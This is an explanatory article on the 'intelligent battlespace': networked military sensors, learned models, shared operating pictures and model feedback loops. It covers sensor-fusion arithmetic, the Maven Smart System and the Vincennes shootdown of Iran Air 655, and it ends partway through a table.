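# The intelligent battlespace: military sensing networks that learn, and what they mean for command and oversight

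## What is meant by an intelligent battlespace

An intelligent battlespace is a theatre of war in which many sensors share a network and software models that have learned from examples interpret their data. Headquarters and units all see the same resulting picture, and results are used to improve the models. "Battlespace" is the military term for everything a commander must take into account in a fight: land, sea, air, space, cyberspace, the electromagnetic spectrum, and the forces and civilians in them. American, Australian and Chinese military writers have proposed versions of the idea under various names, and some armed forces already use parts of it.

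Suppose a drone films a vehicle under trees beside a road. A seismic sensor buried in the verge picks up the vibration of something heavy on tracks, and a few minutes later an antenna on a nearby hill intercepts a short radio transmission from roughly the same spot. Each report alone is weak evidence of an armoured vehicle, because the image shows only part of a hull, a bulldozer could cause the vibration, and anyone with the right radio could have sent the transmission. Together, the reports make an armoured vehicle a good deal more likely.

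Nobody can notice this unless all three reports reach the same place, in compatible formats, before the vehicle leaves. Bringing the reports together like this, even though three different units may own the sensors, is called networked sensing. Learned models then interpret the reports. One model labels the shape in the drone's image as a probable self-propelled gun, and fusion software, which combines reports from several sensors into one estimate of what is where, computes whether the reports concern one vehicle or several. If they concern one vehicle, the network opens a track, a running record of that object's position, movement and supposed identity. The track appears on a common operating picture, a single display of friendly, enemy and civilian positions shared by several headquarters and units.

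Suppose a patrol reaches the trees the next morning and finds a farmer's excavator. In most networks, the discovery changes only one symbol on one map. In an intelligent battlespace, someone also attaches the correct label to the stored image and vibration record, and engineers use them to train a new version of the model that is more likely to recognize the next excavator. This feedback is the fourth part of the idea, and advocates have described it in much less detail than the other three.

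### Training, inference and the steps to a strike

A learned model gets its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. During training, developers give the model many examples with the right answers attached, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers come close to the right ones. Inference is the later use of the model on new data, during which the parameters normally stay fixed. A drone that classifies a thousand vehicles in an afternoon therefore learns nothing from them unless somebody saves the images, checks and labels them, and trains the model again. The U.S. Army's *Aided Detection on the Future Battlefield* describes researchers collecting images at a field event in order to label the objects by type and train sensors to recognise similar objects later. Some models can instead adjust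 their own parameters while in use, which raises separate testing problems.

Command and control means the authority to direct forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment commanders use to exercise it. Soldiers call the sequence from detection to strike the kill chain. A sensor detects an object, and analysts or software locate, identify and track it. A commander decides whether to attack and with what, and a unit fires. Analysts then carry out battle damage assessment, judging what the weapon hit and with what effect. *A Joint Warfighting Concept for Systems Warfare* (2020), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a network whose parts carry out a similar cycle: a sensor grid collects data, a command and intelligence grid interprets the data and supports the decision, an "effects" grid acts, and another grid keeps the rest supplied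 and repaired.

A kill chain breaks if the enemy destroys one link. *Fighting Artificial Intelligence Battles* (Layton, 2021), a paper for the Australian Defence College, describes the American answer, the "kill web", in which the command system looks for the best path through the network at that moment. If the enemy has shot down the drone that found the gun, a satellite may keep watch on it instead, and a ship may fire at it if the artillery is out of range. Learned models can help at any point, from labelling an image to proposing a weapon, and the commander's job differs greatly depending on which of these tasks a model does.

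### From networks that share to networks that learn

The phrase "intelligent battlespace" has no official definition and no single founding text. It is a loose label for related proposals that mostly use other names. The four-part definition is reconstructed from features these proposals tend to share, though not all of them have all four parts.

In 1995 Admiral William Owens, then vice chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, described what he called a system of systems in his introduction to *Dominant Battlespace Knowledge*, a collection of essays edited by Johnson and Libicki. It had three components: sensors, the command and computing systems that interpret their reports, and precise force. Owens predicted that merging sensors with computing would produce dominant battlespace knowledge, which covered everything from automated target recognition to an understanding of the opponent's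 plan. American forces would know more than any opponent about everything of military significance, commanders would match missions to units in a "near perfect" way, and they would learn the effects of each attack far sooner than before. He granted that war would stay chaotic and claimed only that the system would reduce the confusion, though by enough to give the United States a radical advantage for as long as nobody else had such a system.

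Owens argued that the system would let American forces learn faster on a battlefield than their opponents, but in his argument it is soldiers and their staffs who learn. He listed automated target recognition among the system's capabilities without suggesting that it would improve with use.

Much the same is true of network-centric warfare, which Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka set out in a naval journal in 1998 and which became the centrepiece of Pentagon reform under Donald Rumsfeld. *The Implementation of Network-Centric Warfare*, a booklet issued in 2005 by Cebrowski's Pentagon office, the Office of Force Transformation, reduces the theory to four claims, each building on the last. The first is that a robust network improves information sharing. The second is that sharing improves the quality of information and produces shared awareness, meaning that units understand the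 situation in the same way. The third is that shared awareness lets units collaborate and synchronise their own actions, with less waiting for orders. The fourth is that these changes together dramatically increase the effectiveness of missions. The booklet presents this reasoning as a working hypothesis. The second claim is the doubtful one, because two headquarters can look at the same display and draw different conclusions.

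Cebrowski insisted that the theory was about human behaviour and that the network was only an enabler. But *War Isn't A Rational Business*, a reply by the Marine colonel Hammes, described the 1998 article as a forecast of total dominance for whoever owned the better information systems, and criticised it for relying on studies of business firms. On either reading, the machines in network-centric warfare carry and display information. The booklet describes linking "decision aids" to people, sensors and weapons, but none of its four claims involves training those aids on the results of battle.

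*The Internet of Battle Things* (Kott, Swami and West, 2016) introduces the idea that the network itself learns. The paper reports on a planning meeting that the US Army Research Laboratory held in November 2015. Kott and colleagues imagined sensors, munitions, vehicles, robots and devices worn by soldiers, all communicating. In a large city, the network would also include the civilian devices already there, with on the order of a million things per square kilometre. Because nobody could know beforehand how such a mixture would behave, the network would have to learn the behaviour of its own parts and of the people among them, and update what it had learned automatically during the operation. Kott and colleagues expected human attention to run out before bandwidth did. Participants at the meeting guessed that software would have to compress the data by a factor of 10<sup>15</sup>, the ratio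 of a petabyte to a byte. Layers of software "brokers" would pass each soldier only what that soldier needed.

They expected the vision to become dominant in 20 to 30 years, but saw a danger in its central feature, the network's ability to learn. An enemy can repeat a pattern of behaviour until the network learns to treat it as normal, then hide an attack within it. *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield* (Kott and Stump, 2019) set stricter and more specific requirements for learning. These things would have to learn in real time from very few observations, hardly any of them labelled and some of them planted by the enemy. Kott and Stump thought this was clearly far beyond the AI of 2019.

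Layton's concept is less demanding. He summarised military AI as "find and fool": it finds objects hidden in clutter better and much faster than people do, but the enemy can trick it. In his concept for defence, an army places large numbers of cheap sensors across its territory well before a war, so that it can train its models on what the ground looks like when nothing is happening. Once fighting starts, the models filter incoming data, forecast the enemy's moves and assemble a picture that covers every domain. After human commanders approve, guns, missiles or drones attack what the models have found. Layton thought that the cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting might give way to "sense–predict–agree–act", in which the human contribution is to agree. The hardware can be simple. He cited Ocean of Things, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, whose floats detect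 passing ships and cost about $500 each in batches of 50,000. Layton's general concepts for defence and attack do not include retraining the models on the results of the fighting, so most of the learning happens before the war begins.

The Chinese version is called "intelligentized warfare", and its meaning has never quite settled. China's 2015 defence white paper described war as moving towards "informatization", the use of information technology throughout the force. The next, in 2019, placed intelligentized warfare "on the horizon", a change noted by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS, 2022). *China's Quest for an AI Revolution in Warfare*, by the analyst Elsa Kania in The Strategy Bridge, recounts how a senior officer of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) divided the process into stages: digitalization puts computers into equipment, networkization links the equipment,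 and intelligentization adds AI that processes the information at machine speed. In Kania's account, the 2016 defeat of the Go champion Lee Sedol by the program AlphaGo shaped the army's early thinking more than any war did, because it persuaded influential strategists that machines could one day take an integral part in command decisions.

CNA's *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, an American survey of 52 Chinese articles published in 2021, found no agreed definition of intelligent warfare. The Chinese writers repeatedly stressed data, which some called the "new oil", as well as algorithms and computing power. Most of them kept humans in command of autonomous systems, especially at the strategic level. The Chinese army's official newspaper had run more than 70 instalments of a column on intelligentized warfare by April 2023, according to the translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by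 AGI*, an article from that newspaper. Another of the newspaper's articles, which Chinascope's *Theoretical, Strategic, and Operational Foundations of Intelligentized Warfare* summarised in January 2026, called for military theory to be continually refined through practical testing, which is different from retraining a model. Some Chinese experts also doubt that the technology is ready.

The largest official project is the American Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2. It began as JADC2, which the Congressional Research Service's *Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022) summarised as a plan to connect the sensors of all the American services into a single network. According to an extract in USNI News' *Report to Congress on Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2022), Pentagon officials liked to compare the goal to Uber, because the network would match a target with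 a suitable weapon much as Uber's software matches a passenger with a driver. The extra C, for "combined", was added later to signal that American forces normally fight alongside allies (Demarest, *Why 'JADC2' needs yet another 'C,' according to Pentagon officials*, 2023).

The Department of Defense's *Summary of the Joint All-Domain Command & Control (JADC2) Strategy* (2022) organises the plan under three verbs: sense, make sense and act. Machine learning falls under "make sense", which is meant to speed up commanders' decisions and give all the services and their partners a shared, real-time understanding. "Act" includes mission command, in which commanders give subordinates a purpose and let them decide how to achieve it, so that units can carry on when the network fails. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon's JADC2 strategy* (2022) criticised the eight-page summary for giving little idea of how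 the services would carry out the plan. The summary also describes no feedback loop for improving the models.

Work has continued regardless. In February 2024 officials announced a first CJADC2 milestone and presented it as a signal to China, which was pursuing its own counterpart, Multi-Domain Precision Warfare (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*). More than 100,000 personnel now use the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software platform for AI-assisted intelligence, targeting and command (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In June 2026 the US Army was aiming to link two divisions through its new command system by the end of the year (Williams, 2026, *Army aims to sync two divisions using next-gen C2 by year's end*). In January 2026 the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, announced two directly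 relevant projects (Department of War, 2026). Agent Network is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Ender's Foundry is to speed up simulation and build feedback loops between simulation, development and operations. This is about as close as American strategy has come to stating the fourth part openly.

| Proposal | Networked sensing | Learned models | Shared picture | Feedback that improves the models |
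|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant battlespace knowledge (1995) | Yes | Target recognition, with no mention of training | Yes | No |
| Network-centric warfare (1998–2005) | Yes | No, only "decision aids" | Yes | No |
| Internet of Battle Things (2016–2019) | Yes | Yes | Partly: each user gets a tailored extract | Yes, during operations |
| Layton's AI-enabled battlespace (2021) | Yes | Yes, with data gathered before the war | Yes | Not spelled out |
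| Intelligentized warfare (2010s onwards) | Yes | Yes | Implied by joint command | No agreed account |
| CJADC2 (2022 onwards) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not in the 2022 strategy; simulation loops in 2026 |

Learning separates the later proposals from those of the 1990s. Owens and Cebrowski wanted a force to know more by sharing information. The later writers also want machines that have learned to interpret information. Yet the last column contains surprisingly little about learning. Only The Internet of Battle Things calls for a network that keeps learning during the fight, and it does so in a list of research problems. The others tend to present learning as a benefit without explaining how it would work. CNAS, for example, puts "the ability to learn" first among the advantages of the side that combines people and machines better, then goes straight on to the next advantage.

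### Neighbouring ideas and hard cases

A digitised battlespace does less than an intelligent one. Its radios, satellite positioning and screens let each unit see where the others are. The American system Blue Force Tracking, one of the network-centric programmes, does this for friendly vehicles. It replaces marking positions on a map in grease pencil and is very useful, but it does not interpret images or signals. A fully digitised army could still need a person to look at every frame of drone video.

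People often confuse the intelligent battlespace with autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Either can exist without the other. A missile that searches an area for radar emissions and dives on the first source it recognises is an autonomous weapon, even if it has no network and does not learn. A network can also find, identify and track ten thousand vehicles while leaving every decision to fire to a person. Layton's defence concept works this way. His paper also gives the usual terms for degrees of human control: a human "in the loop" must authorise a selected action, a human "on the loop" watches and can intervene, and a human "out of the loop" does neither.

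Kott and Stump also kept munitions under human control, but they did so by assuming that future combatants would comply with a ban on offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control. They did not extend the rule to software. Their defensive cyber agents would find and delete enemy code on friendly machines, mostly without guidance because the enemy would often have jammed the link to any human supervisor. This would carry some risk of breaking the machine they were protecting. The distinction therefore holds by definition, but in practice one network may contain both arrangements, and nothing prevents an army from connecting autonomous weapons to it.

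A decision-support system is software that informs or recommends but formally leaves the decision to a person. A program that ranks possible targets from one stream of video is an example. An intelligent battlespace would contain many such programs and differs from them in scale and connection, so this distinction is less clear than the others. Maven is hard to classify for this reason. It supports decisions, but so many people use it for intelligence, targeting and command that it is already a good part of the network.

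A hypothetical network with thousands of sensors, excellent image classifiers and a common picture in every headquarters, but with models frozen on delivery, would have three of the four parts of the definition. It would probably outperform anything Owens had in mind, yet it would still fall short of the definition. This is slightly awkward, because on a strict reading Layton's concept falls short too. The strict definition is still worth keeping because advocates claim that these networks get better with experience, and a frozen one cannot. Its operators may grow more skilled and its database may fill up with tracks, but an image that the model mislabels today will get the same wrong label next year. The learning loop need not be fast or automatic. A network would qualify if engineers collected its errors and released a corrected model twice a year.

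The other case is a single drone that adjusts its own recognition model in flight but has no communications link. It learns more directly than most real networks do. But no headquarters receives what it detects, no other sensor corrects its mistakes, and if the enemy shoots it down, everything it has learned is lost. The drone alone therefore does not make the battlespace intelligent. If it had a radio and sent its tracks to a headquarters and its corrections to fifty other drones, the system would begin to qualify. The definition sets no minimum number of sensors, and any exact number would be arbitrary.

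## How many sensors become one shared picture

The vehicle under the trees appeared on the common operating picture as one symbol, although three sensors had reported it. American engineers usually sort the calculations in sensor fusion by a scheme from the Joint Directors of Laboratories, a Pentagon body. Zhu, Aldridge and Resha (2007) describe its levels in *Hierarchical Collective Agent Network (HCAN)*. Level 1 estimates where each object is and what it is, and mistakes there pass into everything above it. Level 2 assesses the situation the objects make up, for instance whether six vehicles are a battery moving into position. Level 3 assesses the threat, and level 4 adjusts the sensors and the processing in response to the other levels. Zhu and colleagues thought researchers had spent most of their effort on level 1.

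### From detection to track

Most of what a sensor measures is empty ground, sea or sky. Detection software compares each measurement with a threshold and reports only what exceeds it. Suppose a drone's software examines 10,000 patches of ground in an hour and ten of them contain a vehicle. If it detects nine of the vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the empty patches, it sends nine true detections and about a hundred false ones. Raising the threshold would remove some of the false ones, but the software would also miss more vehicles.

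The software must then match each detection to an existing track, open a new track or discard the detection as a false alarm. It predicts where each tracked object should be, draws a region around that point to allow for uncertainty, and considers only detections inside the region. This works well for a single lorry on an open road. When a military lorry and a civilian lorry pass each other under trees, each detection may fit both tracks, and the software can swap them, attaching the military lorry's record, including its identity, to the civilian lorry. Some trackers keep several possible matchings until later detections settle which is right, but this takes much more computing.

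Once the detections are matched, the software estimates position by giving more weight to the more precise sensor. Say a radar places the vehicle 1,000 metres east of a junction with a typical error of 20 metres, and a drone places it at 1,030 metres with a typical error of 10. The usual weights are one divided by the square of each error, so the drone counts four times as much as the radar. The combined estimate is 1,024 metres, with a typical error of about 9 metres, slightly better than the drone alone. The calculation assumes the errors are unrelated. If both sensors took their own positions from the same faulty navigation signal, the combined estimate would have the same fault but appear more precise than either reading.

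For identity, the software needs a way to revise a probability when a report arrives. Bayes' rule does this, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting this report if the vehicle is military, divided by the chance of getting it if the vehicle is not. Suppose 10% of the vehicles on this road are military, which is odds of 1 to 9. An image classifier labels 90% of military vehicles and 10% of civilian ones "military", so the likelihood ratio for that label is 9. Multiplying 1/9 by 9 gives even odds, or a 50% chance that the vehicle is military. If a second, independent sensor of the same quality also reports a military vehicle, the odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%.

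Now suppose the second report is a copy of the first, forwarded by another headquarters. Of 1,000 vehicles on the road, 100 are military and 900 civilian, and the first report flags 90 of each. An independent second report would flag 81 of those military vehicles and 9 of the civilian ones, which gives the 90% figure. A forwarded copy flags all 180 again. Half of them are civilian, so the chance that any one is military is still 50%, but software that multiplies the odds by nine again will display 90%.

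Strictly, the likelihood ratio for the second report must be calculated given the first. If the second report is an exact copy, the ratio is 1, because the copy would arrive whatever the vehicle was. Many real cases fall between a copy and an independent look. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs, for example, may well mistake the same excavator for a gun. If the second repeats the first one's mistakes half the time, its ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.5, or 1.8, and the probability of a gun rises only to 64%.

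### Sending tracks around without counting them twice

Headquarters tend to exchange tracks, which are conclusions drawn from sensor data, because networks seldom have the capacity to send everybody the raw evidence. A track update of 200 bytes every second needs 1.6 kilobits per second, whereas a video feed might need 4 megabits per second, 2,500 times as much. Suppose one headquarters sends a vehicle's track to a second, which merges it with its own and sends the result back. If the first headquarters treats the result as fresh evidence, it becomes more confident even though nobody has looked at the vehicle again.

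One safeguard against double counting is to record where the data came from. Each report identifies its sensor and the time of the observation, and each fused track lists the reports behind it. A receiver can then ignore whatever it has already counted. In the example, this gives 90% when the second report is independent and 50% when it is a copy. But the lists grow with every merger, and everybody has to use compatible labels. The labels also disclose which sensor saw the target. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, notes that agencies classify command data partly to protect the sources and methods behind them. If an agency removes the source before sharing a track with an ally, the ally can no longer use it to spot a duplicate.

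Covariance intersection is a safeguard for when the history is missing. A covariance matrix, written A or B here, describes how uncertain an estimate is in each direction. The ordinary rule for independent estimates adds their precision in full, so that the matrix P of the result satisfies P⁻¹ = A⁻¹ + B⁻¹. Covariance intersection takes a weighted average instead:

P⁻¹ = ωA⁻¹ + (1 − ω)B⁻¹, with ω between 0 and 1

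If A and B are equal, P equals them, so a forwarded copy adds no false precision. Software usually picks the ω that gives the most precise result. If neither input's precision is overstated, the result's won't be either, however the two errors are related.

Covariance intersection also discounts real confirmation. Suppose one sensor locates a vehicle to within 10 metres east–west and 40 metres north–south, and another does the reverse. If they are independent, the ordinary rule gives an error of about 9.7 metres in each direction, while covariance intersection gives 13.7 metres. The equivalent for identity is to average the two headquarters' log-odds. If each headquarters has reached 50%, the average stays at 50%, whether the second had its own camera or a copy of the first one's report. If it had its own camera, the answer should have been 90%, and the commander may wait for another look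 while the gun drives away.

Level 4 arranges that other look. *Closed-Loop Collaborative Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Resource Management* (Newman and DeSena, 2013) describes the traditional arrangement, in which staff plan sensor flights on a 24-hour cycle, mostly by hand, and each type of sensor has its own chain of tasking and analysis. Newman and DeSena's laboratory at Johns Hopkins built a prototype that uses the fused picture to choose where to point sensors next. It estimates how much each possible movement of an aircraft or camera would reduce uncertainty, weights that estimate by the mission's priorities, sends the commands and fuses the new data. The system would point another sensor at a vehicle stuck at 50%, ideally a sensor that does not share the first one's weaknesses.

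The laboratory tried an early version on a simulated fight in an urban area of Baghdad. Newman and DeSena defined the value of information by how much it improved the commander's picture and did not address whether a better picture would improve the mission. Their loop also differs from the learning in an intelligent battlespace because it changes where the sensors point but can leave the models that interpret the data unchanged.

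### The Maven Smart System

The best-documented working network of this kind is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, draws on public demonstrations, press reports, interviews and unpublished documents from Palantir, which builds the system. The system is sometimes confused with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme begun in 2017 whose products include models that recognise objects in images. The Maven Smart System displays those models' results along with much else. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls it a "single pane of glass" into which outside models feed their results.

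Analysts once carried printouts between terminals. Now satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and documents all reach one interface, which shows the user a map. Computer-vision models draw a yellow box around each object they label as a potential target, and human analysts review and validate the labels. The user can then select a target and see which aircraft or weapons are nearby. A recommendation algorithm ranks these options, and the user can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. After ordering an attack, the user can watch the result through the same sensors. Language models let users ask questions in ordinary English, search documents and look for patterns across thousands of detections.

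So far those language models have been Anthropic's Claude. In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The label requires military suppliers to remove Claude, and Anthropic has challenged the label in court. CSIS found it unclear which company's models, if any, would replace Claude on the platform.

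The claims about Maven come from sources with very different interests:

| Claim | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 | Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, cited by CSIS |
| Users can go from a labelled object to a strike order in one interface | Pentagon demonstrations, described by CSIS |
| All users share a "live, synchronized view of the Battlespace" | Vendor: unpublished Palantir documents |
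| Language-model tools analyse uploaded documents, provide interactive assistants and let users build functions without writing code | Vendor: unpublished Palantir documents |
| The number of users doubled every six months for more than two years | Vendor: Palantir |
| Users rose from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September | A senior Pentagon official, quoted by Harper |
| Language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision | An anonymous official in Manson's book |
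| Maven helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of war with Iran | The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, quoted by Harper |

There is little doubt that Maven is spreading. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) reported a five-year contract to extend the platform to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Marine Corps opened the platform to all its commands in October 2026.

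The accuracy of the picture is much harder to judge. The impressive figures count users or targets, or measure speed, and none gives the share of labels or identities that turned out to be wrong. CSIS asserts that the platform can speed up decisions without loss of analytical rigour, but gives no error rate to support this. It also says the interface "fuses" all available sources. Showing several sources on one map is very useful, but it is different from calculating what they jointly imply. Neither CSIS nor RUSI explains how the platform distinguishes an independent second report from a forwarded copy.

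Maven is only one part of the wider CJADC2 project. The GAO auditors found that early talk of connecting "every sensor-to-every shooter" had fallen out of favour, and a senior Air Force official told them people now largely regarded the idea as unrealistic and unhelpful. In October 2024 the team in charge listed twelve functions that the connected systems should perform, such as tracking targets across domains. But the Pentagon still had no framework for guiding investment or measuring progress, so the services and commands were building their own systems. Units that ran successful experiments had no good way to share what they had learned. Officials named excessive classification among the largest causes of delay, but knew of nobody working on the problem.

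Some of the obstacles are diplomatic. Officials told GAO that even if the United States has data-sharing agreements with both Australia and Japan, those two countries cannot join the same data-sharing network unless they also have one with each other. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2025) likewise found that American links with allies were separate networks, so partners could not see and act on one another's command systems as the strategy intended.

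GAO also recorded successes. Central Command said it could identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day after adopting tools from one series of experiments. The audit dates from April 2025, before Maven's fastest growth. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defence ordered that Maven become a permanent programme, with a possible CJADC2 office as its home. A single platform could reduce the fragmentation that GAO described. It could also worsen another problem the audit identified, because officials from several organisations already feared being locked into one contractor's software.

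### A shared picture can be wrong

Units that share data may still see different displays, because each may filter the data differently. Even when they share a display, they may interpret it differently, or all interpret it the same way and be wrong. Bad data can also guide a strike. RUSI attributes the recent American strike on a school at Minab in Iran to what appears to have been faulty historical data.

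On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and computer system that can track many aircraft at once, and exchanged tracks with other ships over a data link. It had networked sensors and a shared picture but no learned models, so the case shows what can go wrong with the picture even without machine learning.

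The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) compared the crew's memories with the ship's computer tapes. The tapes show the Airbus climbing steadily inside its assigned airway and transmitting the same ordinary transponder code throughout. The crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat.

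The crew's first error was in identifying the aircraft. About three minutes after take-off, a device that interrogates transponders showed its operator a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. The Airbus was not sending that code. The device accepted replies only from a chosen patch of sky, which the operator had to move by hand to follow the aircraft. It was probably still set on the airfield at Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft may have replied. If so, the signal was real, but the operator matched it to the wrong track. He announced a possible F-14 over the ship's internal circuit, and another man attached the label to the track on the large display. Vincennes then reported an F-14 to the task force commander, who had no time to check and agreed that the ship could fire if it warned the aircraft first. By then many people had heard about the F-14, all from reports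 based on the same brief signal.

The track numbers caused further trouble. Vincennes first reported the Airbus to other ships as track 4474, while the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, was tracking it as 4131. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the computer correctly identified both tracks as the same aircraft, kept the number 4131 and reassigned 4474 to an American Navy jet over the Gulf. Rogers then asked about 4474 and was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet.

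The inquiry's timeline fits this account. About two minutes before the missiles hit, an operator on Vincennes briefly selected track 4474 and would have seen an aircraft 110 nautical miles away flying at 448 knots. The Airbus was then about 20 miles away and flying at roughly 360 knots. Two of the crew later remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots and an altitude of 7,800 feet. The Airbus never exceeded about 385 knots before it was hit, and it was at 13,500 feet when the missiles struck.

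Senior officers who endorsed the inquiry explained the altitude error differently. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, wrote that the petty officer who kept reporting a descent could not have been reading his own console, which would have shown a steady climb. Crist accepted a medical team's suggestion of "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress who expects an attack rejects information that does not fit. Both explanations may be right, since a wrong track number could have supplied the false altitude and the expectation of an attack could have kept people from checking it.

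Nobody in a position to stop the firing checked the aircraft's altitude. The large screens that Rogers and his advisers watched could not show it in real time. A small readout directly in front of his air-defence adviser could, but the adviser relied on the voice reports. Three other crew members supported the claim that the aircraft was descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that it was unclear whether they had concluded this independently. If they all got it from the same voice circuit, Rogers had only one independent report instead of four.

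On Sides, the captain looked at the same aircraft and judged that it was not a threat. It was at 11,000 feet, on a course that would take it past his ship, and it was not emitting fighter radar signals. He thought it had not behaved like a combat aircraft, the U.S. Naval Institute recounts. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the more advanced radar on Vincennes gave Rogers a better picture. The ships shared the track, but their captains disagreed about what it meant, and nothing on the network showed the disagreement.

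How much the false altitude mattered is uncertain. The US Department of Defense inquiry concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because the aircraft had taken off from a partly military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had ignored repeated warnings. Recent experience also made an attack seem likely. Of the 150 aircraft that American ships in the Gulf had challenged by radio in the month before, 125 were Iranian military and two were airliners. Yet well over a thousand commercial flights a week crossed the region, nearly all without a challenge. The starting probability in Bayes' rule depends heavily on which of these groups one thinks the unknown aircraft belongs to.

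Aegis was right about altitude and course, which it could measure, but it did not try to identify the type of aircraft, and Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever claimed it could. That the computer was right and the people were wrong is therefore not enough reason to give the computer more of a say. A modern network would probably have a learned model propose an identity, but if the software attached a stray signal to the wrong track, the model would start from the same false evidence as the crew. Crowe's more modest suggestion was to put "ascending" or "descending" on the large display.

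### Jamming, bandwidth and attention

All of this assumes that the reports arrive. Kott and colleagues expect an enemy to jam radio channels, cut fibre links and deprive devices of power, but give no measurements of how much a network would lose. Ten minutes after a network loses sight of a lorry that can travel at 40 kilometres per hour, the lorry could be anywhere in a circle of about 140 square kilometres. A symbol left at its last reported position is misleading unless the display also shows how old the report is. Links also fail without enemy interference, as when Vincennes lost its data link for 28 seconds of the Airbus's seven-minute flight.

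Bandwidth is scarcest near the fighting. Kott and colleagues expected that future civilian devices would typically send data only a few metres by radio before it reached a fibre cable, while military ones would need to send it at least several kilometres. Gkelias, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins for Internet of Battlespace Things (IoBT) Coalitions*, describe the same problem for digital twins, which are virtual copies of equipment or operations, continually updated by software. A more accurate twin needs more frequent data, and it competes for capacity with the equipment it copies. Filtering and fusing data at the sensor and sending only the result saves bandwidth. But, as Kott and colleagues concede, it also makes the underlying data harder to find, and a headquarters may need that data to recognise a duplicate or check a doubtful identity.

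The Vincennes case supports Kott and colleagues' view that human attention is the tighter limit. The correct altitude had already reached the ship's consoles, so a faster link would have made no difference. Rogers was watching the gunboats, and the internal voice circuit was so busy that people struggled to pass information over it. Today's sensors produce far more data. The chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

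Software brokers could cut this down to a few alerts for each soldier, but Kott and colleagues also warned that the wrong information can lead to a worse action than no information. Another drawback of tailoring is that two commanders who receive different extracts no longer have quite the same picture. If the software on one ship had filtered out the climbing airliner as irrelevant, that ship's captain would have had no reason to question the other ship's identification of it as an F-14.

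## What it means for a sensing network to learn from experience

A patrol that finds a farmer's excavator where the network showed a self-propelled gun can report the mistake within a minute. Networks handle such reports in very different ways, nearly all of which people call "learning."

The smallest change is a correction to the database. An operator relabels the track, but the model stays the same and will probably misclassify the next excavator as a gun too.

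To change the model, engineers have to train it further. In central retraining, they add the patrol's correction to labelled examples from the whole force, train a new version, test it and release it to everyone. In field retraining, a unit retrains the model on its own computers near the fighting, usually by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model a little further on a small set of local examples. At first only that unit has the new version. In online learning, there are no separate versions because the model adjusts its parameters as corrections come in. The model that labels vehicles in the afternoon therefore differs slightly from the one engineers tested in the morning.

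Federated learning lets several units train one model without pooling their video. Each unit trains a copy on its own examples and sends the resulting parameters to a coordinating computer, which averages them and sends back the result:

θ = (n₁/n)θ₁ + (n₂/n)θ₂ + (n₃/n)θ₃ + …

Here θ₁ stands for the first unit's parameters, n₁ for the number of examples it trained on, and n for the total across all units. A brigade with half the examples has half the influence. A model with 50 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 200 megabytes, about a ninth the size of an hour of drone video at 4 megabits per second. Sending it would still take more than 11 days over a link with room for only one track's updates, at 1.6 kilobits per second. Averaging also makes mistakes hard to remove. If one brigade mislabelled its excavators, the averaged model spreads part of that error to every other brigade.

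A software agent built on a language model can keep notes. After the patrol's report, it might record that construction machinery is common along this road and that any gun reported there needs confirmation from a second sensor. When a similar case comes up, the software retrieves the note, or the record of the earlier case, and adds it to the text that the model receives. This can change the model's answer without changing its parameters. A person can read and delete such a note, which is not possible with one parameter among 50 million. But unless the designers require approval, the note may influence a recommendation before anyone has read it.

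Finally, the staff may change their own procedures, for instance by requiring a second look before anyone reports artillery near a farm. Owens had this kind of learning in mind in 1995, and it is often the quickest remedy for a known fault in a model.

| Kind of learning | What changes | How fast | Who approves it | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New facts in a database | Tracks, maps and records | Seconds to minutes | The operator who enters them | Yes, if the system keeps the old entry |
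| Central retraining | The parameters of a version that everyone receives | Days to months | A programme office or other release authority | Yes, by reinstalling the earlier version |
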